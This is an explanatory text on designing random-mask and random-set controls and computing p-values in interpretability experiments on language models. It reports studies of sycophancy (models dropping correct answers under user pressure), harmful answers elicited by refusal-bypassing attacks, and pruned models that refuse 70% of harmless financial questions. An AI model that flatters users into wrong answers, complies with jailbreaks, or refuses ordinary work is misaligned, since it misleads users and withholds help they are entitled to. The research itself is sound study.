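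When an experiment targets a single head, there may be few enough alternatives to test them all. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) did this for a head in layer 26 of the model Gemma 4 31B. Removing it lowered the success rate on a test task by 53.3 percentage points, over three times as much as removing a head chosen as a negative control. But when the experiment covered all 32 heads in the layer, three others had larger effects, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. The lowest possible p-value with 32 heads is 1/32, or 0.031.

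The p-value describes how unusual the identified set is among those that the drawing rule can produce, because the identified heads were not themselves assigned at random. A different rule can give a different p-value for the same heads.

### Testing several sets

Researchers who test many sets will find some low p-values by chance. A common remedy is the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and multiplies the lowest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. No corrected value may be lower than the one before it.

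Kadir and Sonntag's experiment shows why testing several head sets calls for many random sets. They ranked the heads of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways, took the top 100 from each ranking, and tested whether the model needed those heads to see the image. They compared each identified set with 20 layer-matched random sets. Seven of the 12 identified sets beat all 20 of their random sets, which gives each a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. This is the lowest p-value possible with 20 random sets, and correcting for 12 tests raises it to 12 × 0.048 = 0.57. No result could therefore have remained significant after correction, however large the effect.

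They then drew 250 layer-matched random sets for each of two rankings. Both identified sets beat all 250, so each had a p-value of 1/251, or 0.004. The correction still had to count all 12 tests, although only two received extra draws, so the first corrected value is 12/251 = 0.048. The second would be 11/251 = 0.044, but it can't be lower than the first, so it is also 0.048. Both results therefore remained significant, just under the 0.05 threshold. If a single random set had beaten one of the identified sets, that set's p-value would have been 2/251, and its corrected value no lower than 0.088.

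With R random controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1). That value is significant after correction for n tests only if n/(R + 1) is at most 0.05, so R must be at least 20n − 1. *Calibrated concept profiles* tested 16 sets of neurons against 320 random sets each, one more than this minimum. By the end of training, eight of the 16 beat every random set and remained significant after correction. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which removes directions in activation space instead of heads, used 500 random directions for eight tests, so its corrected p-values could be as low as 8/501, or 0.016.

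Using b/R is a more serious mistake when there are many tests. If a researcher tests each of 1,024 heads against 1,000 random draws, about one head will get a p-value of zero even if none is special. Multiplying zero by 1,024 still gives zero, so no correction can remove the false positive.

### Variation over prompts and over draws

An experiment with random heads has two sources of uncertainty. The identified set's effect would differ somewhat on other prompts, and the random sets' effects differ from one set to another. Using more prompts reduces the uncertainty about the identified set's effect. The spread between random sets can be estimated more precisely with more sets, but it does not shrink, because heads differ in importance.

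Kadir and Sonntag tested two head sets against 250 random sets. One of the two scored 0.116 on their measure of necessity, about 17 standard deviations above the random sets, which averaged 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.007. Its 95% interval over the 400 test images ran from 0.078 to 0.155, which puts the effect about six standard errors above zero. The comparison with random sets is strong evidence that the set is unusual among sets of heads on these images, and the interval is strong evidence that its effect would appear on other images too.

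Researchers can also confuse the spread of the random sets' scores with the uncertainty of their average. With 250 sets and a standard deviation of 0.007, the 95% confidence interval for the average is only about ±0.001. If the scores were normally distributed, around nine in ten of the random sets would fall outside that interval. An identified set outside it may therefore score no differently from a typical random set, so the fair comparison is with the individual random sets.

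Even the standard deviation can mislead when a few random sets have extreme effects. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model depended on, and the spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. Each of these extreme sets would have shrunk a result expressed in standard deviations. The paper instead reports how far each identified set lies above the random average, in nats. A rank p-value also avoids this problem, because an extreme random set counts no more than one that barely exceeds the identified set.

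Scoring every set on the same prompts also helps, because some prompts are easier to disrupt than others. If the identified set happened to be tested on the easily disrupted ones, it would look more important than it is.

### Huang's five heads

Three of the five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in the last layer. Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 layer-matched sets, which excluded the selected heads. These were the average effects on the held-out copying prompts, with the range that contains the middle 90% of the random sets:

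| Heads | Drop in log-probability (nats) | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | n/a |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No set of either kind matched the selected five, so both p-values are 1/1,001, about 0.001. The 95% interval for the selected heads, which reflects variation across prompts, is 0.353 to 0.474.

Huang then tested whether the five heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer to an arithmetic question by about 0.27 nats on average, which was 0.139 less than the drop for copying. This gap averaged 0.011 for random sets, but 7.8% of them had a gap at least as large as the selected heads' (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to repeating the experiment once with 500 prompts per task and reporting the result either way.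 In the repeat, the selected heads' effect on copying was again larger than that of every random set, but the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, heads selected in the same way had a gap of 0.492, which no random set matched.

Arithmetic is an awkward choice for this comparison because GPT-2 small cannot do it. Log-probability can still fall even when accuracy is already near zero, but when the model gives the right answer a tiny probability, a change in that probability may reflect how likely the model is to produce numbers more than how it adds them. A second task that the model can perform would be a better test.

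### Removing heads one at a time

Huang's experiment measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads alone, and scored each set of five by averaging its heads' individual effects. It never removed five heads together, so the 1,000 random sets required no further runs of the model. Because the selected and random sets were scored the same way, the comparison is a fair test of whether the selected heads matter more individually.

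The low p-value for copying was almost inevitable, because Huang selected the heads with the highest individual effects and the ranking hardly changed on the held-out prompts. If the same five heads are still at the top, no other five can have a higher average. The p-value of 0.001 therefore adds little to the rank correlation of 0.974. The effect sizes, 0.412 against 0.029, are more informative because they show that the selected heads are far above the average head, which a stable ranking alone does not guarantee. The selection did not predetermine the result of the test against arithmetic, because Huang did not use arithmetic to select the heads.

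Averaging individual effects also leaves out the generic sparsification effect. In every measurement the model still had 143 of its 144 heads, so the results cannot show what happens when it loses five. To claim that a model depends on a set of heads, researchers need to remove the whole set at once, and they need to remove each random set the same way.

The difference matters most when heads can substitute for one another, because removing two such heads together may destroy a behaviour that survives the loss of either one alone. GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name has "backup" heads that compensate when the main ones are missing. Erramilli ablated many combinations of 13 heads from this circuit and tried to predict the effects of untested combinations. In an experiment that aimed for effects between 0.5 and 1.5, a model that adds up a separate contribution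 for each head was wrong by 0.486 on average. Allowing for interactions between groups of heads reduced the error to 0.395.

For the eight copying heads in Qwen2.5-7B, adding up individual contributions worked much better. The average error was 0.121, which is small compared with the total effect of 3.454 from removing all eight. Allowing for interactions between pairs reduced the error further, to 0.040. Adding individual effects may be a reasonable shortcut for some sets of heads, but a researcher needs at least a few joint ablations to check whether it works for a given set. In a model as small as GPT-2, joint ablation of many random sets should be practical. Huang's whole experiment took under four minutes on one CPU, without a GPU.

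### How many random sets researchers use

Many studies use far fewer random sets than a useful p-value requires. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two papers from 2026, Gandikota and Bau's *Gaze Heads* and Park and colleagues' *Retrieval heads meet vision*, each used a single random set. The table also includes two studies of neurons and directions, because the arithmetic is the same.

| Source | Identified set | Random sets | Matched on | Lowest possible p-value |
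|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and Bau | 100 heads | 1 | number, range of layers | 0.5 |
| Park and colleagues | 20 heads | 1 | number | 0.5 |
| Erramilli | 8 heads | 1, not random | number, layer, key-value group, attention, output norm | none |
| Pinier and colleagues | 1 head to all heads | 5 | number | 0.17 |
| *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* | top k heads | 5 for each k | number | 0.17 |
| *Borrowed Geometry* | 1 head | 31 (the rest of the layer) | number, layer | 0.031 |
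| Kadir and Sonntag | 100 heads | 20, or 250 for two sets | number, layer; also attention in a second control | 0.048 or 0.004 |
| *Calibrated concept profiles* | neurons | 320 | number | 0.003 |
| *Refit the Probe* | directions | 500 | number, layer | 0.002 |
| Huang | 5 heads | 1,000 of each kind | number; also layer in a second control | 0.001 |

A few random sets can still be informative when the difference is very large. Pinier and colleagues ranked heads by their estimated contribution to the right answer and removed them in that order. Removing 12.5% of the heads this way left accuracy about 43 percentage points lower than random removal did, averaged over 17 models. Ranked removal did more damage than random removal in all 17 models, and this agreement is evidence that five random sets in a single model could not provide.

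Their random sets were also nested. They shuffled the heads into five random orders and removed more and more heads from the front of each, so each larger set contained all the smaller ones from the same order. If an important head comes early in an order, removing it lowers the score for every later set in that order. In the largest models they tested 19 set sizes per order, so the resulting 95 sets amount to only five random draws.

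The compute needed grows quickly because every random set has to be scored on every prompt. A researcher can save compute by starting with about 20 random sets. If three of them beat the identified set, the p-value is already 4/21, or 0.19, and further draws are unlikely to bring it below 0.05. The remaining compute can then go to the identified sets that no random set has beaten.

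## How is a random-mask control built for weights and neurons?

A random-mask control for weights sets randomly chosen weights to zero. It takes the same number from each weight matrix as the identified mask does, with a similar range of sizes. Experiments on weights can remove much smaller shares of a model than experiments on heads. The two main studies below removed between one weight in 100,000 and one in ten million. At that scale a random mask usually has no measurable effect, so the identified mask easily outperforms it. It is harder to build a control that has some chance of matching the identified mask's effect.

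### Why equal sparsity is not enough

The simplest random mask draws weights uniformly from the whole model. It has the same sparsity as the identified mask, but its weights tend to be smaller and in different parts of the model.

A uniform draw takes weights from each matrix in proportion to the matrix's size. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 81% of the weights in each layer's main matrices belong to the MLP block, and only 2% belong to the matrix that computes the keys. An identified mask might take half its weights from key matrices, while a uniform mask would take only about 2% from them. The two masks could then differ in effect just because key matrices are fragile.

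Size matters because most weights in a trained matrix are close to zero, and zeroing a weight of 0.001 usually changes the model less than zeroing a weight of 0.1. Discovery methods tend to pick larger weights, since many of them multiply by the weight's value when scoring it. A mask drawn uniformly at random would then disturb the model less because it would contain smaller weights. Shuffling a mask within each layer, as in the pruning experiments described earlier, preserves the number of weights per layer but not their sizes.

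### Matching by matrix and size

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, matched their random masks on both properties:

1. Count the weights that the identified mask removes from each matrix.
2. Sort all the weights in that matrix by absolute value and divide them into ten bins of equal number.
3. Count the identified weights in each bin.
4. Draw the same number of other weights from each bin at random, without replacement.
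5. Set all the drawn weights to zero together and run the same tests as for the identified mask.

Take an invented model with two matrices, A with 1,000 weights and B with 9,000. The identified mask removes ten weights, eight from A and two from B:

| Matrix | Size bin | Weights in bin | Identified | Left to draw from | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | largest tenth | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| A | second-largest tenth | 100 | 2 | 98 | 2 |
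| A | fifth-largest tenth | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| B | largest tenth | 900 | 1 | 899 | 1 |
| B | fourth-largest tenth | 900 | 1 | 899 | 1 |

On average, a uniform draw of ten weights would take one from A and nine from B, and only one of the ten would come from a largest-tenth bin. The matched draw takes eight from A and two from B, and six of the ten come from the largest-tenth bins.

Identified weights in the largest bin can still be much larger than their controls, because that bin has no upper limit. If a matrix's weights follow a normal distribution, those in the largest tenth lie about 2.1 standard deviations from zero on average. The identified weights in that bin might average four standard deviations, almost twice as much as their controls. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used 20 bins instead of ten,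 but that raises the average in the top bin only to about 2.3. A researcher can check for this by comparing the average size of the two sets, and can avoid it by drawing each control from the weights closest in size to an identified one.

Orgad and colleagues did not match the random mask to the identified weights by matrix row or neuron, because they wanted to test whether those details matter. The identified weights may therefore be more clustered than the random ones. If many of them feed one neuron, zeroing them could disable it, while a random mask would spread the same number of zeroed weights harmlessly over thousands of neurons. An additional control could zero the same number of weights in another neuron in the same layer.

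A random mask over whole neurons must have the same number of neurons in each layer as the identified set. If neurons are also matched by size, a natural measure is a neuron's typical activation multiplied by the norm of its row in the output matrix, W_out.

### The signed importance score

Both studies chose their identified weights with a method that Orgad and colleagues developed from SNIP, the pruning method described earlier. The researcher runs the model on examples of the behaviour and computes the loss L, which rises as the model gives the recorded response a lower probability. Each weight w then receives the score

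I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Setting w to zero changes w by −w, so the loss should change by about −w × ∂L/∂w, which is −I(w).

Suppose a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5. Its score is −0.1, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the response less likely. If the gradient were +0.5, zeroing the weight should lower the loss by 0.1 and make the response more likely. SNIP's usual score drops the sign and would rank these two weights equally, although removing them has opposite effects. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign and prune only weights with negative scores. (Shapira and colleagues put a minus sign in the formula, so they prune weights with positive scores.)

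Each score is a linear approximation of the effect of removing one weight. Shapira and colleagues show that adding up the scores gives the first-order effect of removing many weights together but leaves out interactions between them, as does adding up the effects of single heads. Researchers therefore use the scores only to choose which weights to prune, and measure the behaviour after pruning.

Some of the chosen weights may also be necessary for ordinary tasks. To spare them, the researcher scores every weight again on ordinary questions and instructions, this time ignoring the sign, because a large change in either direction is unwanted. The final mask is a set difference:

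mask = (top q share of weights for the target behaviour) − (top p share for ordinary tasks)

If the first set contains 1,000 weights and 300 of them are also in the second, the mask removes the other 700.

Excluding the protected weights from the identified mask gives it an advantage in tests of general ability, because the random masks in both studies could include those weights. The advantage hardly matters with tiny masks, but for larger ones a fairer control would also exclude the protected weights from the random draw.

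### Harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues applied the method to the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They scored each model's weights on 412 harmful responses and 412 ordinary ones, then pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of them. In an eight-billion-parameter model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

These models normally refuse harmful requests, so a low rate of harmful answers could simply mean that refusal still works. The researchers therefore tested the models with several known ways of getting around refusal and scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant and useful to the requester). In one set of tests that disabled refusal, the unpruned models averaged 0.79, 0.64 and 0.66. Among masks that reduced accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five percentage points, the best lowered these scores by 82%, 95% and 91%.

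The random masks matched the identified ones in number of weights per matrix and size. Over three draws, models pruned with the random masks had harmfulness scores indistinguishable from those of the unpruned models under every attack, and their general abilities were unchanged.

The identified masks had side effects. The largest fall in general ability was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused too often. The pruned Llama model refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2% before pruning.

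### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues used the same method to study sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees or voices doubt. They pruned 1,000 weights from each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, or about one weight in ten million. They computed the scores from 512 examples per model in which the model had given in to the user.

They ranked the weights within each matrix before combining the lists, because scores in different matrices are on different scales. The mask therefore includes roughly the same share of weights from every matrix, as a uniform draw would. So in this study, matching on size changed the control more than matching on the matrix did.

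The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models gave in, with one random mask per model. All the questions are new, and the third and fourth rows also cover kinds of pressure that weren't used to choose the weights.

| Test | Llama: intact | Llama: identified mask | Llama: random mask | Qwen: intact | Qwen: identified mask | Qwen: random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in selection | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
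| Same wording, new dataset | 58.9 | 39.0 | 58.9 | 52.4 | 31.7 | 52.4 |
| User objects after the model answers | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| User argues for a wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 |

In all 24 comparisons, 12 for each model, the identified masks lowered the rate by 17 to 38 percentage points, while the random masks changed it by at most 0.5 points.

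Pruning with the identified masks also made the models less responsive to good corrections. When Llama had started with a wrong answer and a source described as reliable gave the right one, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 6.14 in the intact model but by only 2.86 in the pruned one. The correction therefore multiplied the odds by about 460 before pruning and about 17 after. In Qwen, the rise shrank from 24.86 to 18.72. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy and warranted updating partly depend on the same weights.

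They report random-mask results for sycophancy and general ability, but not for updating. The random masks did so little elsewhere that a large effect on updating would be surprising. A better test of their conclusion is whether pruning makes the models worse at using any information in a prompt. To check this, the researchers gave the models a few examples labelled with made-up words and asked them to label new ones. Accuracy changed little in Llama, from 90% to 88% on one dataset and from 42% to 43% on another, and rose somewhat in Qwen. With 100 questions per dataset, the test could have missed a small loss.

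### What an inert random mask rules out

If pruning matched random weights has no effect, the identified mask's effect cannot come from how many weights were pruned or how many were taken from each matrix. The control also approximately rules out the weights' sizes as the cause.

Even if removing the identified weights changes the behaviour more than removing a random mask does, those weights may have no special connection to the behaviour. Removing any influential weights might have had the same effect. Suppose one weight in 100,000 noticeably influences anything the model does. A random mask of 1,000 weights would then have only about a 1% chance of containing even one of them, whereas the identified mask consists entirely of weights with extreme scores. Removing influential weights, whatever their role, would probably have a larger effect than removing unimportant ones.

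The signs of the scores widen the gap between the effects of removing identified weights and removing random ones. Removing a random weight can make the response slightly more or less likely, so the effects of removing many largely cancel. The identified weights' scores all have the same sign, so their predicted effects add up.

Orgad and colleagues describe the inert result as "expected for models of this size". They cite earlier research on "super weights", single weights whose removal can wreck a model's general abilities. A mask containing one of these would reduce harmful answers more than almost any random mask, because the model could no longer write any coherent answers.

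Three random draws allow a rank p-value no lower than 0.25, and one draw no lower than 0.5, so both studies rely on the size of the difference rather than on a significance test. A thousand draws would allow a lower p-value but would still compare influential weights with unimportant ones.

Tests of general ability can catch some general damage, since pruning a super weight would ruin those scores too. But many benchmarks need only a short answer or a choice among options, while a harmful answer may need several paragraphs of specific instructions, so general damage could spoil the long answers first. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in the pruned models, they often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text. This could reflect either a specific loss or general damage that mainly affects long answers.

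### Stronger controls

A stronger control removes weights that are also influential, but for a different reason.

**Next-ranked weights.** Orgad and colleagues left the highest-scoring weights in place and pruned the same number from just below them in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, though consistently less than the original mask did. The difference was small under one of the milder attacks and large under the strongest combination of attacks. It was also larger in the two Qwen models than in Llama. In Llama, pruning the next-ranked weights harmed instruction following more than pruning the original ones.

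The next-ranked weights reproduce only part of the effect, which the study's main text describes as not reproducing it. This partial effect means that the original mask does not contain all the weights that matter for harmful answers. The effect also falls as the scores fall, which confirms that the ranking carries information. The result cannot show that the weights are specific to harmful answers, because the next-ranked weights also scored highly for them.

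A researcher can use the same method to select weights important for an unrelated behaviour, then test whether the resulting mask affects the original one. Orgad and colleagues did this with factual recall and found that pruning weights that scored highly for trivia answers also reduced harmful answers, roughly in proportion to the loss of factual accuracy.

So influential weights chosen for another purpose can also reduce harmful answers. The original mask differed by doing so with little loss of factual accuracy. The evidence for a separate mechanism is therefore the combination of a large fall in harmful answers and a small fall in accuracy, which a comparison with an inert random mask cannot test.

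Another experiment in the study gives a clearer contrast. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area, such as medicine, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Pruning certain weights before this training reduced the problem. Pruning random weights did not reduce it, and neither did pruning the weights identified for harmful answers, even though those weights strongly affect another kind of bad behaviour.

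Shapira and colleagues also selected weights for factual recall, but compared the sets only by which weights they shared. In Llama, 38.8% of the weights selected for sycophancy were selected again when the method used only claims from reliable sources, but only 1.0% were when it used trivia questions. In Qwen, the figures were 30.2% and 0.7%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 84.7% of the weights in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, which gives a realistic upper limit for the overlap. Two random sets of 1,000 weights would almost never share one, so even the 1.0% for trivia is far above chance, and the trivia set is a much more demanding baseline than a random one. Pruning the trivia set and measuring sycophancy would make the control stronger still.

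To build a gradient-matched mask, the researcher computes |w × ∂L/∂w| for each weight on neutral text, then draws control weights from the same matrix with values similar to those of the identified weights. The control weights should then affect ordinary predictions about as much as the identified weights do. The text has to be neutral so that the controls are not matched on the effect under test.

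For a **damage-matched control**, the researcher enlarges a random mask until it lowers a general measure as much as the identified mask does, before comparing the target behaviour. In the sycophancy study, the identified mask lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 67.9% to 64.3%, while the random mask lowered it only to 67.5%. To match the damage, the researcher would prune more random weights until the score fell to about 64.3%, then test whether the model still gave in to users about half the time. Because the two masks would no longer be equally sparse, this control works best alongside a random mask of equal size.

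### Masks found by optimisation

Some researchers train a mask directly instead of ranking components and removing the top ones. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It freezes the model and adjusts all the gates together to make the correct responses as likely as possible.

A gate could end near 1 because the task depends on the head or because closing the gate makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head whose gate stays open under both helps the task, one whose gate stays closed under both interferes with it, and one whose gate follows the pressure is irrelevant.

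The results depended heavily on the random seed. Across tasks and four Llama models, 84% of heads counted as helpful or interfering in at least one of ten runs. But on a syntax task, only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads, depending on the model, were helpful in every run. Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that many different sets of heads can do the same job. A mask from one run is therefore only one of many possible solutions, even if it beats random masks.

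They also removed the heads with the highest irrelevance scores and found almost no change. This confirms that the scores predict the effects of removal, but those heads are not a random control, because they were selected using scores fitted to identify heads the task does not need.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, trained masks over both heads and neurons. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same components for a fact, such as the capital of France, in an open question and in a multiple-choice one. They trained a separate mask for each combination of fact and question format, using a loss with four parts:

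- removing the selected components should destroy the answer in the target format;
- restoring only those components' activity should bring the answer back when placeholder text replaces the country's name;
- neither intervention should affect other facts in that format, or the same fact in other formats;
- the mask should select as few components as possible.

For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a mask's components lowered accuracy on reworded questions in the mask's own format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

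A random mask of equal size is a weak control for masks like these, because the optimiser searched hundreds of thousands of neurons over 2,500 steps, while a random mask involves no search. A fair control is a mask that the same optimiser has trained for an irrelevant target, with the same loss, number of steps, number of examples and final sparsity.

The masks for other question formats do not provide this control. Each received the same training and had little effect outside its own format, but the third part of the loss explicitly trained it to have little effect there. The result shows that the optimiser could satisfy that term, but not what an equally optimised mask would do without it.

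A better control would leave the behaviour under test out of the loss. For example, a researcher could train a mask on an unrelated fact, with no penalty for damaging the model's recall of the capital of France, and then measure how much the mask damages that recall. Repeating this for many unrelated facts would give a reference distribution for a rank p-value.

Researchers can also use a trivial distinction to test whether the optimiser would find a separate mask for almost any distinction. For example, they could divide the prompts by whether they begin with "please" and train a mask to destroy the answer in one group while sparing the other. If such masks worked as well on new prompts as the masks for question formats do, the existence of separate masks for question formats would be little evidence about how the model stores facts.

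An experiment with step-by-step reasoning shows why the training penalty matters. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on facts about landmarks. For each fact and format, they removed the mask for whichever other format did the most damage. Accuracy fell by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. Removing the mask for the format in use lowered accuracy after reasoning by a similar amount, 12% to 30%.

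Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on the components of several formats. General damage is another possible explanation, because the training penalised side effects only on direct answers. If masks trained for irrelevant facts lowered accuracy after reasoning by a similar amount, general damage would be the simpler explanation.

### Masks over a steering vector

Researchers can also mask coordinates of a steering vector, which they add to the residual stream. This mask removes part of the edit and leaves the model intact, so they measure how much of the steering effect remains. If a few selected coordinates preserve the effect and an equal number of random ones do not, the effect depends on which coordinates are kept, not only on how many.

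In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) removed coordinates from steering vectors that make a model more or less likely to refuse. They estimated each coordinate's contribution from gradients and set the least useful ones to zero. Most of the steering effect survived until they had removed about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen 3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B. When they removed coordinates at random instead, most of the effect survived only until they had removed about 40%.

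Random removal also makes the vector shorter. Removing 40% of the coordinates at random leaves about 77% of its length (the square root of 0.6), and removing 85% leaves about 39%. The effect may therefore fade partly because the edit is weaker, not because the wrong coordinates remain. A researcher could rescale the shortened vectors to equal length, or match the random coordinates to the selected ones on size, as in a magnitude-matched weight mask.

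Cheng and colleagues also tested keeping only the coordinates with the largest absolute values, which uses no information about what those coordinates do. Most of the effect survived up to about 80% sparsity, twice the level reached with random removal. In Gemma 2 2B, gradient-based selection extended this only from about 80% to 85%, so selecting by size alone gave most of its advantage over random removal.

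## Which random sets are the right comparison?

To test a claim, the random sets should be drawn so that the identified set would look ordinary among them if the claim were false. Different claims therefore need different random sets. The reference distribution is the rule for drawing the sets and the spread of results they give. With the same model and intervention, the same heads can beat every random set under one rule and look ordinary under another.

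### Random circuits

Some of the clearest evidence on this choice comes from research on circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe carry out a particular task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a circuit as a set of connections between heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output. To run a circuit alone, they let signals pass normally along its connections and replace the signal on every other connection with either zero or the signal from a similar prompt with different key words.

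They tested four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. Two are in GPT-2 small. One completes a sentence with the right name, and the other completes "greater-than" sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next number should be above 73. The remaining two are in much smaller models. One copies text that appeared earlier, and the other predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the description of a function in Python code.

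The sufficiency test tests whether a circuit reproduces the full model's scores better than random circuits do. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit beats a random circuit less than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and counted how many the circuit beat. If the true rate were 90%, this count would follow a binomial distribution, and 96 or more wins would occur 2.4% of the time. The circuit therefore needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 0.05 level.

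The rank p-value happens to give the same cut-off, because if four random circuits beat the identified one, the p-value is 5/101, just under 0.05. But the two p-values mean different things, and a tiny binomial p-value does not mean that the circuit is rare. Suppose a circuit beats 920 of 1,000 random circuits. The binomial p-value is about 0.02, which is good evidence that the circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits. The rank p-value is 81/1,001, or 0.08, because 8% of the random circuits did at least as well.

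Larger random circuits make the sufficiency test harder. The name and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful to the model than random circuits 90% of the model's size. The copying and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% of the model's size. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a faster method to find circuits, which were more faithful than random circuits up to 60% of the model's size.

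A small circuit can outperform a random circuit containing 90% of the model's connections more easily than their sizes suggest. If a task needs 50 particular connections, a uniformly random 90% of the connections includes all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A small circuit that contains all 50 will outperform nearly every large one that lacks a few of them.

Among the circuits that passed, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the name circuit, with little effect on how well each matched the model. The circuits also did not match the full model closely. A circuit equivalent to the model would score higher than it on about half the prompts, but the name circuit did so on 24% and the other three on 3% to 10%.

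### Drawing from the whole model or from the rest of it

To test necessity, Shi and colleagues removed each of the four identified circuits and compared the damage with that from removing random circuits of the same size. All four passed when the random circuits came only from connections outside the identified circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

An invented network with 40 connections shows how this can happen. Ten connections matter for the task, and losing any two of them ruins performance. The identified circuit has 20 connections, including all ten that matter. Removing random circuits drawn from the other 20 connections does no harm, so removing the identified circuit always does more damage. But over 99% of random 20-connection circuits drawn from all 40 include at least two important connections, so removing almost any of them ruins performance,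 just as removing the identified circuit does.

Drawing random sets from outside the circuit tests whether the connections inside it matter more than those outside. Drawing them from the whole model tests whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing most other sets of the same size. In the invented network, the first claim is true and the second is false. Overlap of this kind may explain the docstring result, since that model has only four layers and no MLP blocks, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

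Drawing random sets only from connections outside the circuit also biases the comparison in the circuit's favor. If a discovery method works at all, the connections it leaves out will be less important on average than those it selects. Comparing the circuit with them is a fair way to check that the method has not missed the important connections, but a poor way to show that the circuit's effect is exceptional.

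### When removing everything does less harm

When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the name circuit or only the greater-than circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros.

The likely reason is that replacing every signal amounts to running the model on the other prompt. In the greater-than task, that prompt might give the year 1901 instead of 1973, and the model then produces a sensible answer for 1901. If it spread its probability evenly over 02 to 99, about 27% would still fall on numbers above 73. Replacing only the circuit's signals gives the rest of the network a mixture of the two prompts, which can move the answer further from the original than replacing every signal does.

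When the replacement signals come from another prompt, larger random circuits do not necessarily do more damage. The identified circuit's advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew when zeros were used, as expected, but it stayed constant with the other prompt's signals. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with this method. A quick check is to remove everything once before drawing any random sets. If that does less harm than removing the identified set, the measure does not track how much of the mechanism is missing, and a good rank on it means little.

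### Why almost any chosen set wins

Most small random sets of heads or connections in a large model, like most random weight masks, contain nothing that matters for a narrow task, so an identified set can outperform them even if it contains only a little that does.

Suppose five of a model's 1,024 heads matter for a task. A random set of ten heads misses all five about 95% of the time. An identified set containing only one of the five and nine irrelevant heads would therefore do more damage than about 95% of random sets, so its effect would be close to significant at the 5% level.

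*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how low this bar can be. It studies a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Each prompt contains five words, a target word and ten distracting words, then repeats the first five words. The model should answer with the target. The researchers drew three sets of prompts for each of four word-frequency bands and for a mixed condition. For every model and set of prompts, they searched for a circuit by removing connections whose loss barely changed the output, which gave 75 circuits.

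They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and all 75 circuits beat all 100 of their random sets. But they drew the connections uniformly, without requiring them to form complete routes through the network. In the largest model, the circuits kept 2.8% of 80,581 connections on average. Copying typically needs a route of three connections, from the input to one head, then to a second head, then to the output. A random 2.8% of the connections has a 0.028³ chance of containing all of a given route, or about 1 in 45,000. Such sets can hardly do the task, so they are easy to beat. The random circuits that Shi and colleagues drew are harder to beat because they consist of complete paths from input to output.

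The 75 circuits also differ from one another. In the largest model, two circuits found with different prompts from the same frequency band shared only a little over half of their connections. Both outperformed every random set, so that result is no evidence that either one is the only circuit for copying.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found some connections only in circuits for one frequency band, which could suggest that the model had special machinery for copying rare words. Adding these connections to the core that all the circuits shared raised accuracy by roughly 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1% to 3%. The random comparison showed that the connections mattered, but it couldn't show whether they were specialised. Testing them across bands showed that they helped with words from the other bands 81% to 97%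 as much as with words from their own, so they are useful for copying in general.

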